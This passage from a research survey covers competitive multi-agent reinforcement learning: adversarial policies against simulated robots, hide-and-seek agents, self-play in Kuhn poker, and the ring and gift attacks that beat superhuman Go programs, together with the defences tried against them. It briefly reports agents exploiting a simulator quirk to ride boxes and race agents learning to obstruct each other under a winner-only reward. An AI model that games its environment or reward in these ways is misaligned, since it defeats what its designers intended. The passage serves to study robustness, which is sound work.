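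In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the adversary stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. The adversary lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so strange behavior alone does not explain the adversary's success.

The researchers then hid the opponent from the runner by fixing that part of its observations at a typical starting position. With the opponent hidden, the runner lost 78% of games against the ordinary blocker, up from 47%, but won 99% against the adversary. The adversary's success therefore depended on the runner observing it rather than on physically obstructing the runner.

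The original rewards may help to explain why self-play had not prepared the runner for this. A blocker that stopped the runner but ended on the ground received 0, so the adversary would have averaged −140 (0.86 × 0 − 0.14 × 1,000). The ordinary blocker would have averaged at best −60, if it always finished on its feet. Blockers in the original training therefore had little reason to lie down, even though the runner would have lost many more games if they had. Gleave and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded their adversary for any win.

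The attack was less reliable in Sumo, where a wrestler that falls loses. The adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One humanoid victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of bouts, fewer than ordinary opponents did. Bansal's team had counted a bout as a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it, but Gleave and colleagues changed the rule to make this a loss for the wrestler that fell.

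Ants were much harder to attack than humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the size of the observation that the adversary controls, since an ant's joint positions take 15 numbers and a humanoid's take 24. But an ant is also harder to knock over, and their comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Retraining repaired part of the weakness. A runner that trained further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but lost its ability to beat the ordinary blocker. A runner trained against both resisted the adversary equally well, though the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against each retrained runner, and these won at least as often as the first had. The retrained runners no longer fell without contact, but the new adversaries lay on the ground and tripped them. Researchers later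 found similar failures in Go programs that play better than any human.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, built stronger attackers for the same games. They trained another network to imitate the victim and added its prediction of the victim's next action to the attacker's observations. In Kick and Defend, their best attacker won 89% of games, compared with 48% for the earlier method and 28% for the ordinary goalkeeper. Retraining also worked better. A kicker trained against a mix of this attacker and the ordinary goalkeeper raised its win rate from 10% to 91% against the attacker and from 71% to 87% against the ordinary goalkeeper. However, the kicker had practised against that same attacker, so the 91% does not show how it would do against a newly trained one.

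Their sumo results depend heavily on how draws count. They set the attacker's reward to its original reward minus the victim's, which makes a win worth 2,000, a loss −2,000 and a draw 0, so a draw is no longer as bad as a loss. Against the ant, their best-known variant won 3% of bouts and won or drew 80%, while the ordinary opponent won 39% and won or drew 56%. The attacker looks stronger if draws count as successes, but its losses exceeded its wins by 17 percentage points, compared with 5 for the ordinary opponent.

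### Hide-and-seek between teams

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) extended the curriculum argument to teams. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game.

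After that, every hider received 1 at each step if no seeker could see any hider and −1 otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite. This made the game zero-sum between the teams, apart from a penalty of 10 for leaving the play area. The agents could not send messages and acted only on their own observations, but the part of the learning algorithm that estimated future rewards used information about the whole environment. When the researchers limited it to what an agent could see, training with the same amount of computation never got past the stage where seekers use ramps.

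Nothing in the reward mentioned boxes or ramps, yet the agents developed a series of strategies and counter-strategies:

| New behaviour | Approximate number of games played |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From early in training |
| Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away before building | 110 million |
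| Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Agents could ride boxes because of a quirk in the simulator. An agent standing on a box and holding it could push itself forward, and the box moved too. Baker and colleagues had expected the series to end when the hiders locked the ramps.

The hiders also appeared to divide the work. When building a shelter, they often fetched separate boxes. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more, though having more hiders would explain some of this increase even without much coordination. All six stages of strategy also appeared in games with one hider and one seeker, so they did not require teamwork.

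The environment mattered more. Without walls, games between teams of varying size reached only four stages, and one-on-one games reached two. An opponent can create new problems only if the environment allows it, and Baker and colleagues acknowledged that their environment probably contained no further stages. Progress also required large-scale training. In one measurement, the agents took 132 million games and 34 hours to start locking the ramps, and when the team greatly reduced the data in each update, training never converged.

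A team's reward was a poor measure of progress, since one side's improvement can offset the other's. Baker and colleagues therefore trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each of five new tasks with the same objects. They compared the results with those of agents trained from scratch and agents previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
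|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Find the right order in which to lock four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents starting from scratch, but slower to learn |

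The last result is the most informative, because hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. The researchers also tested agents from each stage of training. Performance on the return task rose steadily, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage did about as well as later ones, even though they had not yet learned to use any tools. Baker and colleagues think that the useful transfer came from the agents' general way of representing the environment, and that their specific skills were too entangled to reuse. Skills learned from an opponent can therefore look general on video but still depend on the game in which they were learned.

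### Boxing robots and racing drones

Recent projects have moved this kind of training to physical robots, but it still requires help at the start and varied opponents. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained humanoid robots to box. They first recorded professional boxers and taught a network to reproduce their movements. The boxing policy then chose among these movements instead of controlling all 29 joints directly. It practised on a stationary target before facing an opponent that was also learning.

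Both steps mattered in simulation. The full method won 98.5% of bouts against a boxer that had skipped the target practice, and 95% against one trained only on target practice. It also won 76% against a boxer trained only against the latest version of its opponent, and 69% against one trained against randomly chosen old versions. The method, which researchers had earlier used for poker, also trains a second policy to imitate the average of the agent's past behaviour. The team ran the boxers on two physical robots and reported stable fighting. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *X-Box*, then trained a single network to box with four different robot bodies. It won 97.6% of bouts against the previous best method, and its physical robots fought without falling. These win rates are all against existing opponents, and an adversary trained against the frozen boxers, as in Gleave and colleagues'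 experiment, would be a harder test.

The clearest recent evidence on choosing opponents comes from Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Three simulated drones with nets tried to catch a fourth within ten seconds. Half of the pursuers' training games were against the latest evader. The other half were against old versions, chosen with a probability proportional to (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the pursuers' score against that version. An evader against which they scored 0.2 therefore came up 64 times as often as one against which they scored 0.9. The table gives the percentage of games in which the pursuers made a catch:

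| Pursuers trained against | Scripted evader | Evader trained against the latest pursuers only | Evader trained against latest and old pursuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scripted evader | 65.2 | 23.0 | 3.5 |
| The latest evader only | 69.3 | 50.9 | 22.5 |
| Latest and old evaders | 88.1 | 93.3 | 88.4 |

The pursuers in the bottom row had trained with the evader in the last column, so their result against it may overstate their skill. But they also caught the other two evaders, including the scripted one, far more often than the pursuers that had trained with those evaders.

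Designers still depart from strictly opposed rewards when these cause unwanted behaviour. Gavin and Bronz gave neither side a reward when the other crashed, so that the drones would learn to chase and escape instead of forcing crashes. Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1*, found that rewarding only the winner made training unstable and led the agents to focus on obstructing each other. They instead rewarded each car on every lap for its time gap to the other, added a bonus for finishing first, and called the result a non-zero-sum game. However, one car's lead is the other's deficit, so apart from ties the two cars' rewards always add up to the bonus. Over a fixed number of laps, this gives the same incentives as a zero-sum game. The important change was that agents received feedback on every lap and earned more for a larger lead.

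*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) came closer to isolating the opponent's effect by comparing a drone trained against a rival with one trained alone on the same rewards. A drone received 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind and 50 for completing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and abrupt commands. On the harder of two tracks, with obstacles added, the drone trained alone completed none of its 50 runs of three laps, while the drone trained against a rival learned to get around the track. The advantage was smaller on the easier track without obstacles, where the drone trained against a rival won 62% of its races against the one trained alone.

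In simulation, the drone trained against a rival won 91% of its races across all tracks and opponents. It also learned to adjust to its opponent, slowing from an average of 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second when the other drone had crashed. With physical drones, each pair of policies raced three times on the easier track. One opponent had transferred badly from simulation and consistently lost to the other opponents. Its erratic flying was unlike anything the drone trained against a rival had met in training, and all three races between them ended in draws after collisions. In two of those races, the drone trained against a rival was clearly ahead when they collided.

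## Small poker games: how self-play reaches, or misses, an unbeatable strategy

The win rates of the wrestling robots and racing drones depended on which opponents they met, and nobody knows the optimal strategy for those games. In a small enough card game, a computer can find an optimal strategy and measure exactly how far a trained policy falls short of it. Researchers therefore use small card games to check whether self-play leads to an equilibrium.

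### Kuhn poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn published the standard example in 1950. The deck has only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player then either checks, which adds nothing to the pot, or bets one chip.

- After a bet, the second player either folds and gives up the pot, or calls by adding a chip.
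- After a check, the second player either checks too or bets one chip. If the second player bets, the first player must fold or call.

If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player wins or loses two chips when someone calls a bet, and one chip otherwise.

Suppose the first player bets or calls only with the King. The second player can then fold to every bet and bet after every check. The first player wins one chip with the King and loses one with either other card, an average loss of 1/3 of a chip per hand. Betting with every Jack as well as every King is also a mistake, because half of the bets are then bluffs and the second player should call with the Queen. Each bluff then loses two chips, while checking and folding the Jack would have lost only one.

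The first player has infinitely many optimal strategies. Each is fixed by the probability *b* of bluffing with a Jack, which can be anything from 0 to 1/3:

| First player's card | Probability of betting | Probability of calling after a check and a bet |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | b | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | b + 1/3 |
| King | 3b | 1 |

The first player bets with the King three times as often as they bluff with the Jack. So when the second player holds the Queen and faces a bet, the first player has the Jack one time in four. Calling averages (1/4 × 2) − (3/4 × 2) = −1 chip, the same as folding. If the first player bluffed more often, the second player would gain by always calling. If the first player bluffed less often, the second player would gain by always folding.

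The second player has only one optimal strategy. With the King, the player always bets or calls. With the Queen, the player checks when possible and calls a bet one time in three. With the Jack, the player never calls, but bluffs one time in three after a check. If the first player bluffs with the Jack against this strategy, the bluff loses two chips when the second player has the King. When the second player has the Queen, it loses two chips a third of the time and wins one chip otherwise, averaging zero. Overall, the bluff loses one chip on average, the same as checking and folding.

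The value of the game is the first player's average result over the three cards. With a Jack, the first player loses 1 chip on average. With a Queen, checking and then folding to any bet loses 1 to a King and wins an average of 1/3 from a Jack, for an average of −1/3. With a King, betting wins 1 from a Jack and an average of 4/3 from a Queen, for an average of 7/6. The mean of these three results is −1/18, so the first player loses about 0.056 chips per hand even with perfect play.

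Two training runs may settle on different values of *b*, but equilibrium policies are interchangeable here, so the first player from one run still averages −1/18 against the second player from the other.

### Bluffing without a message channel

Neither player can send a message, but a bet still carries information because players bet with some cards more often than others. A bluff with a Jack can succeed because most bets come from Kings. Bluffing requires both hidden cards and opposed interests. If the cards were face up, the second player would call the Jack's bet, and if the players shared a reward, they would gain nothing by misleading each other about their cards.

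A bluff also differs from cheap talk because a failed bluff loses an extra chip. If the first player could announce "I have the King" without risking a chip, it could do so with every card, and the second player would learn nothing. The reward has no term for deception, but every equilibrium includes bluffing because the second player's only optimal strategy includes it.

### Why self-play can go in circles

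Two agents that train against each other's latest version may never reach these frequencies. In Kuhn poker, they could go through the following steps:

1. The first player bluffs often with the Jack.
2. The second player learns to call with the Queen.
3. Bluffs now lose money, so the first player bets only with the King.
4. The second player learns to fold the Queen.
5. Bluffs pay again, and the first player goes back to them.

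Each change improves an agent's results against its current opponent, so rising rewards during training do not show that either agent is getting closer to an equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure because paper is the best response to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors.

Smaller steps do not solve the problem. In matching pennies, let *u* be 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the matcher's probability of heads, and let *v* be the same quantity for the mismatcher. Both are zero at the equilibrium, and the matcher's average payoff is *uv*. If each player takes a step of size η in the direction that improves its own payoff, the update is

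u ← u + ηv
v ← v − ηu

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium, u² + v², by 1 + η². The players circle the equilibrium and slowly move away from it. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, observed this circling in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors.

### Averaging over past play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past choices. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' averages approach an equilibrium, though their latest choices may keep cycling. An agent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors is predictable at each moment, but its average is one third of each, which is the equilibrium strategy.

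The agent therefore has to play the average of its past policies, which is awkward when each one is a large neural network. Neural fictitious self-play, the method used to train the boxing robots in RoboStriker, trains a second network to imitate that average. Training against randomly chosen old versions is a looser form of the same idea, but the agent plays many of its games against weak opponents. In a small football game, Zhong and colleagues found that agents trained this way improved more slowly than agents trained by any other method tested.

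### Best responses to a growing pool

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) builds a pool of policies in rounds. In each round, it plays the policies against each other, computes an equilibrium of the resulting score table, trains a new policy as a best response to that equilibrium mixture, and adds it to the pool.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool contains only rock, the process adds paper. The equilibrium of a pool with rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the process adds scissors next. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time. The process then stops because no new policy can gain against that equilibrium.

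In the worst case, the pool has to include every deterministic strategy. The second player in Kuhn poker can face six different decisions, each with two options, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such strategies. Each additional decision at least doubles that number.

Zhong and colleagues trained several pairs of agents at once in a pool of fixed size and matched each agent with its hardest opponent in the pool. In football, a five-in-a-row board game and robot sumo, these agents earned higher ratings than agents trained against the latest, the best or a random earlier version of themselves. However, the comparison gave each agent the same number of games and did not count the computation used to train the rest of the pool. In robot sumo, training four pairs took 10.8 hours, compared with about 2.4 hours for an ordinary run.

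### Staying close to a reference policy

The third remedy penalises an agent for moving too far from a reference policy. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, have each player maximise

expected return − λ × average KL(π ‖ ρ)

where π is the player's policy, ρ is the reference policy and λ is the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the two policies differ at a given decision:

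KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a) / ρ(a)]

The sum is over the available actions *a*. It is zero when the policies agree and grows as they move apart. If θ stands for the weights of the policy network, each update is

θ ← θ + η(g − λk)

where *g* is the direction that raises the expected return fastest and *k* is the direction that raises the divergence fastest. The program estimates both from sampled games. After a set number of updates, 10,000 in most of the team's experiments, the current policy becomes the new reference, and training continues.

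Matching pennies shows why the penalty helps. With a simpler penalty that pulls both players directly towards the equilibrium, each step multiplies their squared distance from it by (1 − ηλ)² + η², where η is the step size and λ is the penalty strength. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, this factor is about 0.97, so the players spiral inwards. Without the penalty, it is 1.01 and they spiral outwards.

That example is unusually easy because the reference strategy is already the equilibrium. Normally the agents converge to a strategy between the reference and the equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, a fixed penalty for deviating from random play would make agents sometimes call with a Jack, which can never win. Repeating the training, each time with the previous result as the new reference, gradually reduces this error.

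Yu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of NashPG moves closer to an equilibrium in every round and converges to one. NashPG itself has no such guarantee, partly because it ends each round after a fixed number of updates. With this form of penalty, the proof also requires an equilibrium in which players use every strategy with a probability above zero. Even Kuhn poker has no such equilibrium, because optimal players never call with a Jack.

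Another option is to keep the reference fixed and gradually weaken the penalty. In a test on Kuhn poker, exploitability fell at first but rose again as the penalty became small.

EMAgnet, by Maidment and colleagues, moves the reference slightly after every update instead of replacing it at intervals:

θ_ref ← (1 − τ)θ_ref + τθ

Here θ_ref is the reference network's weights, and τ is a small number. If τ = 0.01, an old policy's influence on the reference halves about every 69 updates.

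### Exact results in small games

To calculate exploitability exactly, a program fixes one player's policy and works backwards through the game to find the other player's best response. At each decision, it weights every possible hidden situation by how likely it is under the fixed policy, then chooses the action with the highest average return, as in the Queen calculation above.

Maidment and colleagues calculated exploitability in this way for EMAgnet and two baselines. The baselines used a penalty towards uniformly random play that weakened on either a linear or a power-law schedule. The researchers tested three basic games: Kuhn poker, a rock-paper-scissors game with unequal payoffs, and a four-card version of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. They also made harder versions in which a player had to steer across a small grid to select an action, and forfeited if it failed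 to arrive in time. The table gives average exploitability over 24 training runs:

| Game | Random reference, linear | Random reference, power law | EMAgnet, latest policy | EMAgnet, reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with steering | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
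| Goofspiel with steering | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker with steering | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

In ordinary Kuhn poker, a best response to EMAgnet's policy would gain an average of 0.013 chips per hand, about half as much as against the baselines. EMAgnet did no better than the baselines in basic rock-paper-scissors. The team's explanation is that a random reference keeps pulling the agent towards useless actions, while a moving reference stops doing so once the agent has learned to avoid them. EMAgnet's advantage in the steering games fits this explanation.

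These results also depended on tuning. For each method and game, the researchers tried 700 combinations of settings and chose the one with the lowest final exploitability. That is possible only when exploitability takes little compute to calculate.

Yu and colleagues compared NashPG with four earlier methods: neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which uses a fixed random reference, and regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), which also replaces its reference at intervals. They could calculate exploitability exactly in four of their seven games:

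| Game | Distinct situations a player can face | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | Exact |
| Leduc poker (six cards, two betting rounds) | 936 | Exact |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe (hidden moves) | About 23 million | Exact |
| Dark Hex on a 3 × 3 board (hidden moves) | About 27 million | Exact |
| Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em | At least 1.3 × 10²⁰ | Estimated |
| Liar's Dice | At least 2.9 × 10²⁰ | Estimated |
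| Battleship | At least 2.9 × 10³⁵ | Estimated |

NashPG matched or beat the other methods in the four exact games, with no clear advantage in Kuhn poker. When the team gave R-NaD the same underlying learning algorithm as NashPG, R-NaD's results got worse in the smallest games, but most of the gap between the two methods disappeared in the larger ones. This suggests that NashPG's lead over R-NaD was not mainly due to a better way of using the reference.

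In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) tried to train policies with fewer real games. Their program learns a model of the game and also trains the policies on games simulated by that model. In phantom tic-tac-toe, adding this to R-NaD matched the final exploitability of ordinary R-NaD with about a quarter as much real play. In Leduc poker, the default version did worse than ordinary R-NaD because the model had not learned how the cards are dealt. Even the model in a tuned version sometimes dealt both players the same card.

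### Estimating exploitability with an attacker

In the larger games, researchers freeze a policy and train an attacker against it, which gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

A weak attacker can make a poor policy look safe. The honest first player in Kuhn poker loses 1/3 of a chip per hand to a best response. If the attacker has not yet learned to bluff and bets only with the King, the honest player wins one chip with the King and loses one with the Jack. With the Queen, it wins one chip from a Jack and loses one to a King. Its average result is zero, which is better than the −1/18 of a chip per hand that an optimal first player can guarantee. The test would therefore make the honest policy look better than an optimal one.

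Giving every policy's attacker the same amount of training makes the comparison fairer but does not remove this problem, since some weaknesses take longer to find than others. In Yu and colleagues' larger games, the attackers trained for 10,000 updates and the policies they attacked for 250,000. The adversaries that beat the simulated robots also trained for much less time than their victims, so a short attack can expose a weakness. But if one fails, a longer attack may still succeed, as it did against strong Go programs.

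Holeček and Lisý trained ten attackers for each seat and kept the best result. The table gives the sum of the estimated gains in the two seats, which is twice the exploitability, at the end of training:

| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, 5 × 5 grid |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.732 | 1.022 |
| MMD with learned model | 0.763 | 0.817 |
| R-NaD | 0.356 | 1.155 |
| R-NaD with learned model | 0.168 | 1.169 |

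The learned model helped R-NaD in Goofspiel and MMD in Battleship, but made little difference in the other two cases. Results for R-NaD in Goofspiel varied widely between training runs, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

In direct matches, the agents with learned models beat the ordinary agents in Battleship. The researchers found no difference in win rate in Goofspiel, although the attackers had found the largest improvement there. As in matching pennies, an agent can break even against one opponent and still have a weakness that another could exploit.

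Yu and colleagues also used both tests. In Battleship, NashPG's average payoff against neural fictitious self-play was 0.174, equivalent to winning about 59% of games. Against MMD it was only 0.004, too small to distinguish from chance. The rankings from direct matches broadly agreed with those from the attackers, which gives some support to both tests. However, both would miss a weakness that neither the attackers nor the other agents had learned to exploit.

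### When rankings name different winners

Researchers may disagree about which agent is best even without considering how exploitable the agents are. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents for a two-player version of Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands in which drawing the wrong card can lose the game at once. In one tournament, each of 50 agents played 500 games against every other agent. The 20 highest-rated agents then played 2,000 games per pair.

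The study ranked the agents in two ways. The first, a rating based on individual games, favours agents that win the most games in total. The second counts the matches each agent wins, treating all games between two agents as one match. An agent that wins 70% of the games in two matches and 45% in two others has won 57.5% of its games but half of its matches. An agent that wins 52% of the games in three matches and 48% in a fourth has won 51% of its games but three quarters of its matches.

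Two of the trained agents, here called A and B, show this difference:

| Tournament | Agent | Games won | Matches won and lost | Rank by games | Rank by matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents | A | 58.5% | 38–11 | 1st | 8th |
| 50 agents | B | 57.0% | 47–2 | 2nd | 1st |
| 20 agents | A | 53.9% | 8–11 | 2nd | 9th |
| 20 agents | B | 54.5% | 19–0 | 1st | 1st |

Agent A won heavily against weak opponents but lost to many strong ones. In the larger tournament, its win rate ranged from 37% against its hardest opponent to 76% against its easiest. Agent B's ranged from 49% to 70%.

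No single ranking could place every agent in the larger tournament above the ones it beat. Among the top 20 agents, 15% of all possible groups of three formed a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The ranking changed again when the agents played opponents from outside the tournament. In one training set-up, agents played a fixed set of opponents more often and earlier copies of themselves less often. Its three agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th by matches in the smaller tournament, but had the best results against two language models that none of the agents had played before. The language models won 7.3% of games against these agents, and 14.8% against agents from a set-up that differed only in this setting. These agents also did best against a random player and a rule-based program, but they had trained against both. Ananda Kumar trained each set-up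 with only one random seed, so the effect of the fixed opponents needs to be confirmed with more seeds.

Some ranking methods allow for circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used two of them to compare game-playing programs. AlphaRank models a population that keeps switching to strategies that beat its current one, and ranks each strategy by the share of time the population spends on it. Soft Condorcet Optimization treats the results of each game as votes and looks for ratings that agree with as many votes as possible.

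These methods make rankings more consistent but still compare agents only with the others in the tournament. In a tournament where one agent always plays rock, another paper and the third scissors, a fair ranking would tie all three, although each would lose every round to a best response.

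## Go: superhuman programs beaten by weaker ones

In Kuhn poker, a computer can measure exactly how close self-play comes to an equilibrium, but the best-known successes of self-play are in games far too large for this measurement. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White gets extra points for moving second, usually including a half point that rules out draws.

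The zero-sum guarantee applies to Go, which has two players with strictly opposed interests, no hidden information and no messages. Without draws, one colour can always win however the other plays, so an equilibrium policy that alternated between black and white would win at least half its games against any opponent. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to compute such a policy or check directly whether a program has found one.

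### How KataGo learns

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest open-source Go program. It follows the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. For any position, KataGo's neural network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before it moves, the program also looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each of these steps is a visit. Starting from the current position *x*, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

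V(c) + α π(c) √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimated chance of winning over the positions searched after move *c*, π(c) is the network's probability for that move, S is the number of positions searched from a given point onwards, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried. At the opponent's turns, the search looks for the moves that are worst for KataGo. KataGo then chooses among the most visited moves. In training, the network learns to predict both the search's choices and the winner of each self-play game, so the next search starts from better estimates.

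In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate that the version they studied played like a weak professional without search, and that it played better than any human when it searched with more than about 128 visits per move.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

Wang and colleagues adapted the earlier attack on simulated robots. They froze KataGo's network and trained an adversary from scratch to beat it. The adversary also used tree search, but at KataGo's turns it drew moves from KataGo's network instead of assuming that KataGo would play like the adversary. This requires running the network on any position, which anyone who downloads KataGo can do. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so it first played early versions of KataGo and moved to later ones as it began to win. It then faced the newest network with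 more and more search.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary learned to win by getting KataGo to pass when it was about to lose under the scoring rules in use. After its last move, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but it could not beat KataGo with 32 or more visits per move. KataGo had trained on the scoring rules in use, and the researchers had switched off its options for human-style play. Both facts count against some people's suggestion that KataGo was just following human custom, in which players would agree to remove the adversary's hopeless stones before scoring.

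They then barred KataGo from passing early, which made the first adversary lose every game, and repeated the attack. The second adversary also beat KataGo without the ban, using 600 visits per move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but a search of ten million visits takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo and less than 2% as many games.

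These results give a lower bound on exploitability. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the adversary played both colours equally often, it averaged 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 at 4,096 visits. KataGo's exploitability at that setting was therefore at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1.

### The circular group

The second adversary wins by leading KataGo to build a large ring around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside, fills the last empty points beside it and captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Search probably helps so little because the same network evaluates the positions in the search tree and misjudges those too. The adversary won only on boards of at least 12 × 12, where it managed to set up the ring.

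A possible cause is how the network judges whether a group of stones is safe. A group with two "eyes", which are separate empty spaces inside it, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests that the network may pass partial counts of eyes from stone to stone. In a ring of stones, the count could travel all the way round and include the same eye more than once, so a group with too few eyes would look safe.

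The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats strong humans, but even weak amateurs beat the adversary. The results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so Wang and colleagues had not simply found a way to train a stronger player with less compute.

Humans can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and repeated its strategy without a computer's help, winning 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that the team did not help run. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) describes Pelrine as an amateur. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against several more Go programs. The trained adversary transferred less well. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program,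 ELF OpenGo, though even the best human players almost never beat either.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

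Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new attackers against each:

- **Practice positions.** KataGo's official training continued to include ring positions, and the team attacked its networks from December 2023 and May 2024.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** In each of nine rounds, a KataGo network trained against the latest attacker in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest. The attacker then trained against the improved network.
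- **A different kind of network.** KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points. The team trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

None of the defences held against every new attacker:

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
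| December 2023 network | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the same training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Network after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Network after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

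The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's online summary. The May and December networks faced different attackers, so their results don't show that the May network was weaker.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one in return. The attacker arranges the board so that this recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules of Go forbid. The attack worked poorly when KataGo searched more, but it exposed a weakness unrelated to rings. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to its training, but the May network still lost to a new ring attack.

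The nine rounds gave partial protection. The final network lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier attackers, and the separately trained attacker rarely beat it at 4,096 visits. But that attacker won most games at 512 visits, where KataGo is already superhuman, despite using less than 5% as much computation as the network. The rings differed between attacks mainly in their size, their place on the board and the stones inside them. Humans find all the versions about equally easy to defend against, but the networks had to learn them almost one by one. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that more efficient ways to find new attacks would allow a much broader defence.

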